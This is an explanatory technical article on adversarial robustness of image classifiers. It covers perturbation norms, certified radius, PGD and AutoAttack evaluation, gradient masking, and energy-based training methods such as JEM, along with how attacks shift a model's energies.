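# Energy-based and certified-radius training for adversarially robust classifiers

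## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often make one err with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input so small that a person would not notice it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under an attack that took a single step per image.

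Two families of training methods address this weakness. Energy-based training makes the classifier also model how likely its inputs are. Certified-radius training enlarges the radius around an input within which the prediction provably cannot change. Researchers judge both by the same few quantities, which are easy to confuse.

### Logits, norms and perturbation size

Write an input x as a list of d numbers and its true label as y. The network computes one score per class, the logits z₁ to z_K, and predicts the class with the largest. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

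p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The negative of a logit can also serve as an energy, and energy-based training starts from this fact. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a label other than the correct label y. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and the whole defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes this assumption from cryptography, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret is a poor one.

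A norm measures how small a perturbation δ is. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the summed squares. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The evaluator chooses a norm and caps it at ε, the perturbation size. An L∞ cap lets the attacker change every number by up to ε at once. An L2 cap limits the overall length of δ, so the attacker can make small changes to many numbers or a larger change to one.

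The distance to the decision boundary depends on the choice of norm, as a linear classifier with two inputs shows. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant, a positive score means class A, and a point has a score of 2. Moving directly opposite the weight vector lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of length, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away in L2, and the perturbation that reaches it is (−0.24, −0.32). Under L∞, the attacker lowers both inputs by the same amount t, which lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the score reaches zero at t = 2/7, or about 0.29. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that the distance is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is their L2 norm for L2 perturbations and the sum of their absolute values for L∞.

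That sum grows with the number of inputs, which is part of why image classifiers are so vulnerable. If a linear score has 3,072 weights of 0.01 each, changing one input by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing every input by that amount, each in the harmful direction, moves it by almost 1.

### The datasets and their customary sizes

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 contains the same number of images in the same format, but in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

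The usual perturbation limits, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set these limits for its public leaderboard of robust models. The usual L2 limit on ImageNet is 3.0.

Perturbation sizes in different norms are not directly comparable, and the usual L∞ and L2 limits each allow changes that the other rules out. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes every one of them by the L∞ limit of 8/255, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker held to that L2 limit can change a single colour value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L∞ limit allows.

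The limit ε is meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters an image's true label. Mądry and colleagues note that this fails when an attacker can change each pixel by more than 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors identify the attacked images almost perfectly. However, the attack doesn't try to evade detectors, and an attacker who knew of one presumably would. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum because a classifier that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

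### Robust radius and certified radius

Instead of fixing ε and asking whether an attack succeeds, one can ask how far away the nearest success lies. This distance is the robust radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, define it in L2 as

R(x, y) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ at which f(x′) ≠ f(x), if f(x) = y; otherwise 0

where f(x) is the predicted label. (Strictly it is an infimum, since the nearest such point may sit exactly on the boundary.) In the linear example R is 0.4, by a formula. Deep networks have no such formula. Computing the radius exactly in L1, the norm that sums absolute changes, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, and Zhai and colleagues think the same very likely holds for L2.

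Any successful attack of size r shows that the robust radius is at most r. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the robust radius, so no perturbation smaller than it changes the prediction. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) list the main ways to obtain a certified radius: formal verification, randomized smoothing, and networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes.

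If a certifier for the same linear classifier uses only the fact that the score changes by at most 10 per unit of L2 distance, the certified radius is 2/10 = 0.2, half the true value. If a weak attack changes the predicted class at a distance of 0.55, the two results together place the true radius between 0.2 and 0.55. A certified radius depends on the proof method as well as the network, so it can grow because the network has become more robust or because someone has found a tighter proof.

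### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Averaging over a test set gives three figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack of size ε. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no change up to size ε alters the prediction. For one classifier, one norm and one ε, they always stand in this order:

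certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

If an input counts towards certified accuracy, no perturbation within ε changes its label, so no attack can succeed on it and it also counts towards robust accuracy. But an input can count towards robust accuracy without counting towards certified accuracy, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that changes the label, or the input may be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

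The certified lower bound on robust accuracy is sometimes close to the upper bound found by attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network built for certification on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. At an L∞ perturbation size of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Such a small gap is unusual. On harder data, certified accuracy is often far lower than attacks suggest, especially when the network wasn't trained for certification, so Croce and colleagues left certified results off their leaderboard.

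### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

The best-known defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the allowed perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to choose weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee correct labels under every allowed perturbation. In practice one approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), whose L∞ step is

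x_new = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each input number to increase the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves each number by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, the 2017 paper's settings for CIFAR-10, PGD can change a colour value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale to anything from 112 to 128, moving it by 2 at each step. It starts from a random point in that range. If that point is 127 and the gradient is positive, the step leads to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. With the same gradient sign, a starting value of 117 would move to 119, which needs no projection. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image in training,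 which makes the method take several times as much computation as ordinary training.

Their wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, but the network kept 50.0% accuracy under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. As evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence about gradient methods, but it does not rule out a rare and much worse perturbation that such methods seldom reach.

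### AutoAttack, and why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed one may mean either that no adversarial perturbation exists or that the step size was wrong. Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness figures to plain PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes p_y so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, which gives PGD no direction for its next step.

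Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls.
- The same procedure on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
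- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full set. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

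AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, but when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack alone with 30 restarts, its accuracy fell to 7.40%. Their software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that use randomness at test time because standard attacks estimate their gradients badly, so its rankings are of little help in judging classifiers that add noise to each input before answering.

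### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a classifier appear robust by giving attacks misleading gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks adapted to each of the seven broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training was among the defences that did not rely on masking.

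They also listed five symptoms, which authors of new defences now routinely check for. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a full set of results for one network:

| Symptom of masking | Result for the 2024 network |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | Accuracy 76.31% after one PGD step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Black-box attacks, which lack the network's gradients, beat white-box ones | 59.17% under perturbations made on another network, 43.65% under its own |
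| Attacks of unlimited size leave some accuracy | 0% at ε = 255/255 |
| Random sampling finds perturbations that gradient attacks missed | None found in 100 random points per image |
| A larger ε does not help the attack | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

The network passes the five checks, although one of them used only 100 random points, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. The checks can reveal a flawed evaluation, but passing them does not show that an evaluation is sound. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that show none of the symptoms, even though earlier evaluations had overstated their robustness. In those networks, one term of the attack's loss outweighs the other, so the search is not blocked but moves in a poor direction.

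### Accuracy as a curve

Measuring robust accuracy at a single ε also doesn't show how quickly it falls as perturbations grow. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting robust accuracy at every perturbation size, using attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation on each image. When they varied ε beyond the usual value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking. Only five of the 20 had been trained against L2 perturbations, which probably explains some of the movement. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

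AutoAttack did fairly well as an attack in the same experiments. Scionis and colleagues score each attack by how closely its curve follows the best result from their whole pool, with 100% for a perfect match. On 13 defences held back for testing, AutoAttack always scored above 98% under L∞. It did worse under L2, dropping to 93.67% on one ImageNet network, so L2 figures that rest on AutoAttack alone deserve somewhat more suspicion.

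## Reading a classifier as an energy function

An energy-based model assigns each possible input x a single number, the energy E(x), and converts it into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means high probability. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for images. In CIFAR-10, for example, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can take 256 values, so the sum would have 256^3072 terms, a number with about 7,400 digits.

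Z is the same for every input, so comparing two inputs doesn't require it. An input whose energy is 3 lower than another's is e³, or about 20, times as likely. Training has to account for Z because every change to the network's weights also changes Z.

### Two energies from one set of logits

A classifier's logits already define such a model, as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out. Their method is called JEM, for joint energy-based model. It defines the joint density of an input and a label as

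p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

so the joint energy is E(x, y) = −z_y. Adding up the joint density over all labels gives the density of the input alone, and with it the marginal energy:

p(x) = Σ_j exp(z_j) / Z

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the softmax probability of class y, so reading the classifier as an energy function does not change its predictions.

It does give a meaning to something that softmax ignores. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities alone but shifts the marginal energy, as two inputs to a three-class network show:

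| Logits | Class probabilities | Sum of exponentials | Marginal energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 58.3 | −4.07 |
| (7, 4, 3) | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 1,171.3 | −7.07 |

The network gives the class the same probability in both cases, but under the energy reading the second input is about 20 times as likely as the first. Ordinary training does not control this difference because cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities. The shared constant can therefore drift, and a standard classifier's marginal energies need not reflect how likely each input is. JEM adds a second loss to correct this.

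### How JEM trains

JEM maximises the joint likelihood of each training image and its label, split into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The second part, log p(y | x), is minus the cross-entropy, which the network can compute exactly. Only log p(x) has to be approximated, which adds no error to the classification term. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained on the other split, log p(x | y) + log p(y), accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1%, against 92.9% for JEM.

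Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, its gradient with respect to the weights θ has one term for the real image and one for Z. The term for Z turns out to be an average over images x′ drawn from the model itself:

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = average over x′ of [∂E(x′)/∂θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ

Following this gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model produces. The two effects balance when the model's images are distributed like the real ones.

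To obtain the images x′, JEM uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the step

x_new = x_now − (α/2) · ∂E(x_now)/∂x + Gaussian noise

Each step changes the pixels to lower the marginal energy, then adds noise to keep the search from settling in the nearest minimum. In theory, the variance of the noise should equal α, and α should shrink over time. JEM keeps α fixed at 2. Noise with that variance would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would drown out pixel values that run from −1 to 1, so JEM uses 0.01 instead. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. It is in effect gradient descent with a little noise, stopped after a fixed number of steps.

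Starting from fresh noise for every update took at least 80 steps. JEM instead keeps a replay buffer of 10,000 earlier samples and continues from those, a technique that Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, had used shortly before. With the buffer, 20 steps are enough. One update then goes as follows:

1. Take labelled images from the training set and compute the cross-entropy.
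2. Take starting images from the buffer with 95% probability, or uniform noise otherwise.
3. Run 20 SGLD steps on them to get samples x̂.
4. Compute the generative loss, E(x) − E(x̂).
5. Add the two losses, update the weights, and put x̂ in the buffer.

If a real image has an energy of −4.07 and a sample has an energy of −7.07, the generative loss is their difference, 3. The update reduces this loss by raising the real image's logits and lowering the sample's. The paper's pseudocode gives the generative loss the opposite sign, which would raise the energy of real images.

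Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so JEM is many times slower to train than a plain classifier. JEM reached 92.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of this gap came from Grathwohl and colleagues' removal of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. That change alone lowered the standard network's accuracy to 93.6%.

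### Why runs diverged

JEM's training runs regularly broke down. The generative loss has no lower bound, so a network that easily separates real images from samples can keep pushing their energies apart. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the numerical instability to this missing bound. In stable runs, the energies of real images and samples stay in the same range.

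The replay buffer was a common cause of instability. It occasionally returned a sample with higher energy than random noise, and that sample's gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring unusual samples, but found no such fix that stabilised training without hurting performance. They resorted to lowering the learning rate, adding SGLD steps, or restarting from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed.

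The buffer also made samples early in their chain of SGLD steps almost always look like frogs, and late ones like cars. A proper sampler's output would not depend on the age of the chain in this way. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still reports instability in JEM and two of its successors.

### Why modelling inputs might bring robustness

The argument for robustness has three premises:

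- **Attacks lead to unlikely inputs.** A small L2 or L∞ distance keeps an image close to the original, but doesn't keep it in a region where the classifier had training data.
- **A density model behaves sensibly there.** Its training covers samples from outside the data as well as real images, so it should not be confidently wrong about inputs it finds unlikely.
- **Sampling can undo the attack.** SGLD lowers the energy of an image, so a few steps at test time might move an attacked image back to a likely one before the network classifies it. This is called refinement.

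Grathwohl and colleagues also note that energy-based training resembles adversarial training. Both methods use gradient steps to make images that strongly activate some part of the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that activation.

All three premises are open to objection. An attacker aims to change the label, which doesn't require making the image less likely. The next section covers measurements of how often attacks do make it less likely.

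JEM's density is also a rather poor guide to whether an image comes from another dataset. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a real test image gets a higher score than an image from another dataset, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With log p(x) as the score, JEM reached 0.67 against both photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-100. An ordinary classifier's top class probability reached 0.93 and 0.85, respectively. JEM's density seems to reflect features that have little to do with plausibility. The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars, and within a class the highest values went to objects centred on white backgrounds.

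Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed it until the network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. Car-like features appeared in JEM's images, while the ordinary classifier gave unstructured noise that probability. They concluded that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, could not confirm this. They took images from other datasets and searched within an L2 distance of 1.0 of each image for the point where the network was most confident. With confidence as the score, JEM's average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.15, which means the altered images usually received more confidence than in-distribution ones. After the same search, the AUROC was 0.02 for an ordinary network and 0.57 for an adversarially trained one.

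Refinement can fail because SGLD moves an image towards a nearby region of low energy, which may belong to the wrong class. When Du and Mordatch ran their sampler on clean test images, the object changed in about 10% of them. It changed in about 30% when they first corrupted the images with noise or masked part of them. An attacker who knows about the refinement can also choose a perturbation that survives it.

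### The first robustness tests

Du and Mordatch trained a model with a separate energy for each class and classified an image by picking the class with the lowest energy. This makes a poor classifier, because each class has its own unknown normalising constant. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 49.6%, but it fell slowly under attack. Du and Mordatch attacked the energies with 20 steps of PGD, then ran 10 sampling steps from the attacked image for each class before classifying. For L∞ perturbations larger than 13/255, the model was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

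That attacker had no gradients through the sampling steps. Du and Mordatch report that PGD was less successful when they included the sampling. This is not very reassuring. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so if using it makes the attack weaker, the attack probably isn't working properly.

Grathwohl and colleagues gave their attacker gradients through the sampling, averaged over five random runs. Their PGD attack used 40 steps and 20 restarts, and they also ran two attacks that use no gradients. PGD was the strongest, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. JEM was much more robust than an ordinary classifier in both L2 and L∞, and more refinement steps made it more robust still, but at many perturbation sizes it was less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. The attacks required so much computation that they were run on only 300 test images.

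They also attacked Du and Mordatch's model again with the missing gradients included. It was still more robust than JEM for perturbations above 12/255, and than the adversarially trained baseline above 18/255. Modelling the inputs may explain only part of this robustness. Du and Mordatch also constrained the Lipschitz constant of their network to keep sampling stable, which limits how fast the energies can change under any perturbation.

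### What later attacks found

Stronger attacks left much less of JEM's robustness. These are the published figures for CIFAR-10, and the original test and the first two re-tests used JEM without refinement:

| Measured by | Norm and size | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 19.8% |
| Croce and Hein | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 6.36% |
| Croce and Hein | L∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 42.55% |
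| Augustin and colleagues | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 40.5% |
| Augustin and colleagues | L2, 1.0 | AutoAttack | 6.77% |
| Jiang and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 7.28% |
| Jiang and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 4.28% |
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 40.5% |

The two most recent comparisons, published at CVPR 2026 and ICLR 2026, give JEM 4.28% and 40.5%. Both used AutoAttack, and the difference comes from the norm. Augustin and colleagues tested one JEM network both ways and found 40.5% at an L2 size of 0.5 but only about 7% at an L∞ size of 8/255. (The 40.5% in the ICLR paper is probably their figure, reused.)

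JEM gains some robustness without training on attacked images, whereas an ordinary network scored 0% at an L2 size of 0.5. But the gain covers only small perturbations, and adversarial training does much better. It scored 75.73% at the same L2 size in Yin and colleagues' comparison, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 44.04% at 8/255 when Croce and Hein tested it.

The results for refinement are worse. At 8/255, Grathwohl and colleagues had reported 41.8% accuracy with one sampling step and 47.6% with ten, while Croce and Hein found 8.15% and 9.92%. The original figures came from only 300 images and could be off by about six points, which is far too little to explain the gap. Croce and Hein did not adapt their attack to the refinement; they attacked the network without it and reused the same images. Even so, ten sampling steps recovered fewer than four percentage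 points of accuracy, and they lowered clean accuracy by almost two points.

This seems to contradict an experiment in the JEM paper, where refinement corrected many images that had fooled the unrefined network. The results probably differ because the earlier attack looked for the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The resulting images lie just across the decision boundary, where a slight move can bring them back. An attack that uses its full perturbation budget can push an image further past the boundary.

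Some of JEM's successors have much higher scores. Jiang and colleagues report 41.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for JEM++, which changes how the sampler starts and moves. That would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples, and I would want a second measurement before relying on it.

The paper checks its own new method for gradient masking, but not JEM++. Results for another successor, SADA-JEM, give some reason for caution. Jiang and colleagues measured 43.64% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but Yin and colleagues measured 31.93% under AutoAttack at an L2 size of 0.5. Augustin and colleagues found the L2 setting easier than 8/255 for every network they tested whose accuracy was not already zero.

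### Networks that settle into a low-energy state

"Energy-based" also has another meaning, used for networks trained by equilibrium propagation. There, the energy describes the network's internal activity while the image stays fixed. Unlike JEM's energy, it does not measure how likely the image is.

Such a network has feedback connections from each layer to the one before. Given an image, the layers update one another repeatedly until their activity stops changing, and this steady state gives the network's output. During training, the network first settles without a push, then settles again with a small push towards a lower loss, and once more with an equal push towards a higher loss. The difference between the two pushed states gives the weight update, and each layer's update uses information only from neighbouring layers.

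These networks might be robust because a slightly altered image could lead to the same steady state as the original. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested this with a network of four convolutional layers and a final readout layer. They compared it with a similar network trained in the ordinary way and with adversarially trained versions. Their attacks were PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack and C&W, which weighs the size of the perturbation against its success instead of fixing a limit. Some of the results:

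| Dataset and attack | Equilibrium propagation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (L2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, L2 0.49 | 44% | 15% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack, L∞ 8/255 | 47% | 13% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, L∞ 3/255 | 27% | 15% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, L∞ 8/255 | 6% | 7% | 17% |

Mansingh and colleagues describe the robustness as comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. This is true for Square Attack and for averages over all attacks and perturbation sizes, where the CIFAR-10 scores are 0.58 and 0.60, but not for PGD or AutoAttack at the usual sizes. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the advantage over ordinary training disappears.

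Under the C&W attack, however, the equilibrium network did better. At the strongest setting on CIFAR-100, it kept 29% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network kept about 4%. But C&W has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so a high remaining accuracy may only mean that the attack stopped too early.

In the published tables, the equilibrium network's AutoAttack figures on CIFAR-10 are identical to its L2 PGD figures at all four sizes, which looks like a copying error. The adversarially trained network scores 82% on clean CIFAR-10 images but 85% under a weak PGD attack, which should be impossible on the same images. Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient masking by letting the network settle for longer before attacking it. The attack grew stronger until about 60 or 70 steps and then levelled off, whereas masking should have made it weaker. A direct test of their explanation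 would measure how far an image can move before the network settles into a different state, but they left that for later work.

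## What an attack does to an input's energy

The case for energy-based training rests partly on the premise that attacks produce inputs to which the model assigns low likelihood. Two research groups have measured this and appear to disagree, but most of the disagreement disappears when joint energy is distinguished from marginal energy.

### The loss is a difference of two energies

Writing out the softmax in the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, gives

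L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j) = E(x, y) − E(x)

so the loss is the joint energy minus the marginal energy. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, used this identity to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. An attacker who wants a higher loss can raise the joint energy, which means lowering the true class's logit, or lower the marginal energy, which usually means raising the logit of a wrong class.

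Take a three-class network and an image whose true class is the first:

| Input | Logits | Joint energy | Marginal energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (4, 1, 0) | −4 | −4.07 | 0.07 |
| Attacked, wrong logit pushed up | (2, 6, 0) | −2 | −6.02 | 4.02 |
| Attacked, all logits 3 lower still | (−1, 3, −3) | 1 | −3.02 | 4.02 |

Both attacked images get the same class probabilities, with under 2% for the true class. But under the model, the image with logits (2, 6, 0) is about seven times as likely as the clean one, while the image with logits (−1, 3, −3) is about a third as likely. A successful attack can therefore lower or raise the marginal energy.

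PGD moves an input up the gradient of the loss, which is the gradient of the joint energy minus the gradient of the marginal energy. The part that lowers the marginal energy points in the same direction as an SGLD step without its noise, so ordinary PGD partly behaves like a sampler moving toward likely images.

PGD can succeed by raising the joint energy alone. Zhu and colleagues built such an attack and tested it on a standard network with 94.39% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At an L∞ size of 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% under the usual attack.

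### Likely or unlikely?

Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, measured the marginal energy of attacked images in standard classifiers. They used untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong label, at 8/255. The attacked images had much lower marginal energy than clean ones, meaning that the networks assigned them a higher likelihood than real photographs. Their energy kept falling as the attack took more steps.

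The difference was large enough to use for detecting attacks. Flagging every image below an energy threshold caught 98.38% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.62% of clean ones.

Jiang and colleagues, however, state that perturbations almost surely move images out of high-density regions into low-density, high-energy ones. As evidence, they plot distributions of the joint energy with the true label for clean images and images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, across standard, adversarially trained and JEM-type networks. A successful attack tends to raise this energy because it makes the true label fit the image badly. The joint energy can rise while the marginal energy falls, as it does for the image with logits (2, 6, 0).

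The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, and the conflict comes from how Jiang and colleagues interpret theirs. An image's density depends on its marginal energy, and a high joint energy shows only that the model assigns a low density to the image *together with its true label*.

Jiang and colleagues could still be right about the real distribution of photographs. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* that PGD lowers marginal energy, but they pointed out that lower energy makes an input more likely only according to the model. Norm-limited attacks are known to move images off the real data distribution, and a standard classifier's marginal energy need not match that distribution. Beadini and Masi's result may therefore reflect how poor the classifier's implied density is more than where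 attacked images lie.

How an attack changes JEM's marginal energy remains an open question. Unlike standard training, JEM's training shapes that energy, so results from standard classifiers may not apply. Jiang and colleagues tested JEM, but their plots show joint energy, and their averages give the size of the change without its direction. The direction matters for refinement, which lowers an attacked image's marginal energy. If the attack has already lowered that energy below the clean image's, lowering it further is unlikely to move the image back toward the clean one.

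### The direction depends on the attack

A targeted attack with cross-entropy lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label t, E(x, t) − E(x), which tends to raise the marginal energy E(x). This loss cannot fall below zero and its gradient fades as the probability of t approaches 1, so the attack has a natural stopping point. An untargeted attack instead raises the loss for the true label y, which has no upper limit. Once a wrong class w dominates, that loss is roughly z_w − z_y, and further steps can keep raising z_w and lowering the marginal energy long after the predicted label has changed.

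Mirza and colleagues compared attacks on a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Untargeted PGD sharply lowered the marginal energy, while AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD raised it. Square Attack and C&W, which are designed to change the label with little effect on the logits, barely changed it.

In a follow-up by much the same group, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found another exception. FGSM takes a single step of size ε to increase the same loss as untargeted PGD, but it raised the marginal energy, perhaps because one step follows the loss so crudely.

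An attacker can also control the marginal energy directly. To evade their own detector, Beadini and Masi designed High-Energy PGD, which maximises

L + λE(x) = E(x, y) + (λ − 1)E(x)

At λ = 1, this is Zhu and colleagues' joint-energy attack. Beadini and Masi set λ to 1.2, which slightly rewards higher marginal energy. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the energies of attacked and clean images largely overlapped, which made the detector useless. The attack still reduced accuracy from 84% to 0%, and it needed only slightly more steps than ordinary PGD.

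### Energy during adversarial training

In adversarial training, the attack raises an image's joint energy and the update lowers it again, the reverse of what happens in JEM. Zhu and colleagues observed both changes throughout 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10. The effect of the updates on the marginal energy fluctuated around zero.

The energies also change in characteristic ways when adversarial training goes wrong, which it does in two forms:

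- **Robust overfitting** mostly affects training with multi-step attacks. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall.
- **Catastrophic overfitting** mostly affects training with single-step attacks. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD collapses to 0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack shoots up.

Mirza and colleagues tracked the marginal energy of each clean training image minus that of its attacked version. This difference stays near zero early in training. It rises steeply when catastrophic overfitting begins, so the attacked images have much lower marginal energy than the clean ones. During robust overfitting, it drops below zero, so the attacked images have higher energy.

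According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), catastrophic overfitting occurs when a new decision boundary forms along the direction of the training perturbation and small perturbations become more effective than large ones. The single-step attack always takes a full-sized step, so it misses the nearby errors that PGD can find.

Some training perturbations then lower the loss instead of raising it. The 2025 paper gives good reasons to doubt earlier work that blamed collapse on the number of these "abnormal" examples. One training run collapsed despite producing far fewer of them than a run that stayed stable, and TRADES (described below) produced many without collapsing. Just before a collapse, however, the abnormal examples shift to higher energy and loss. Mirza and colleagues conclude that abnormal examples are a symptom of a distorted decision boundary.

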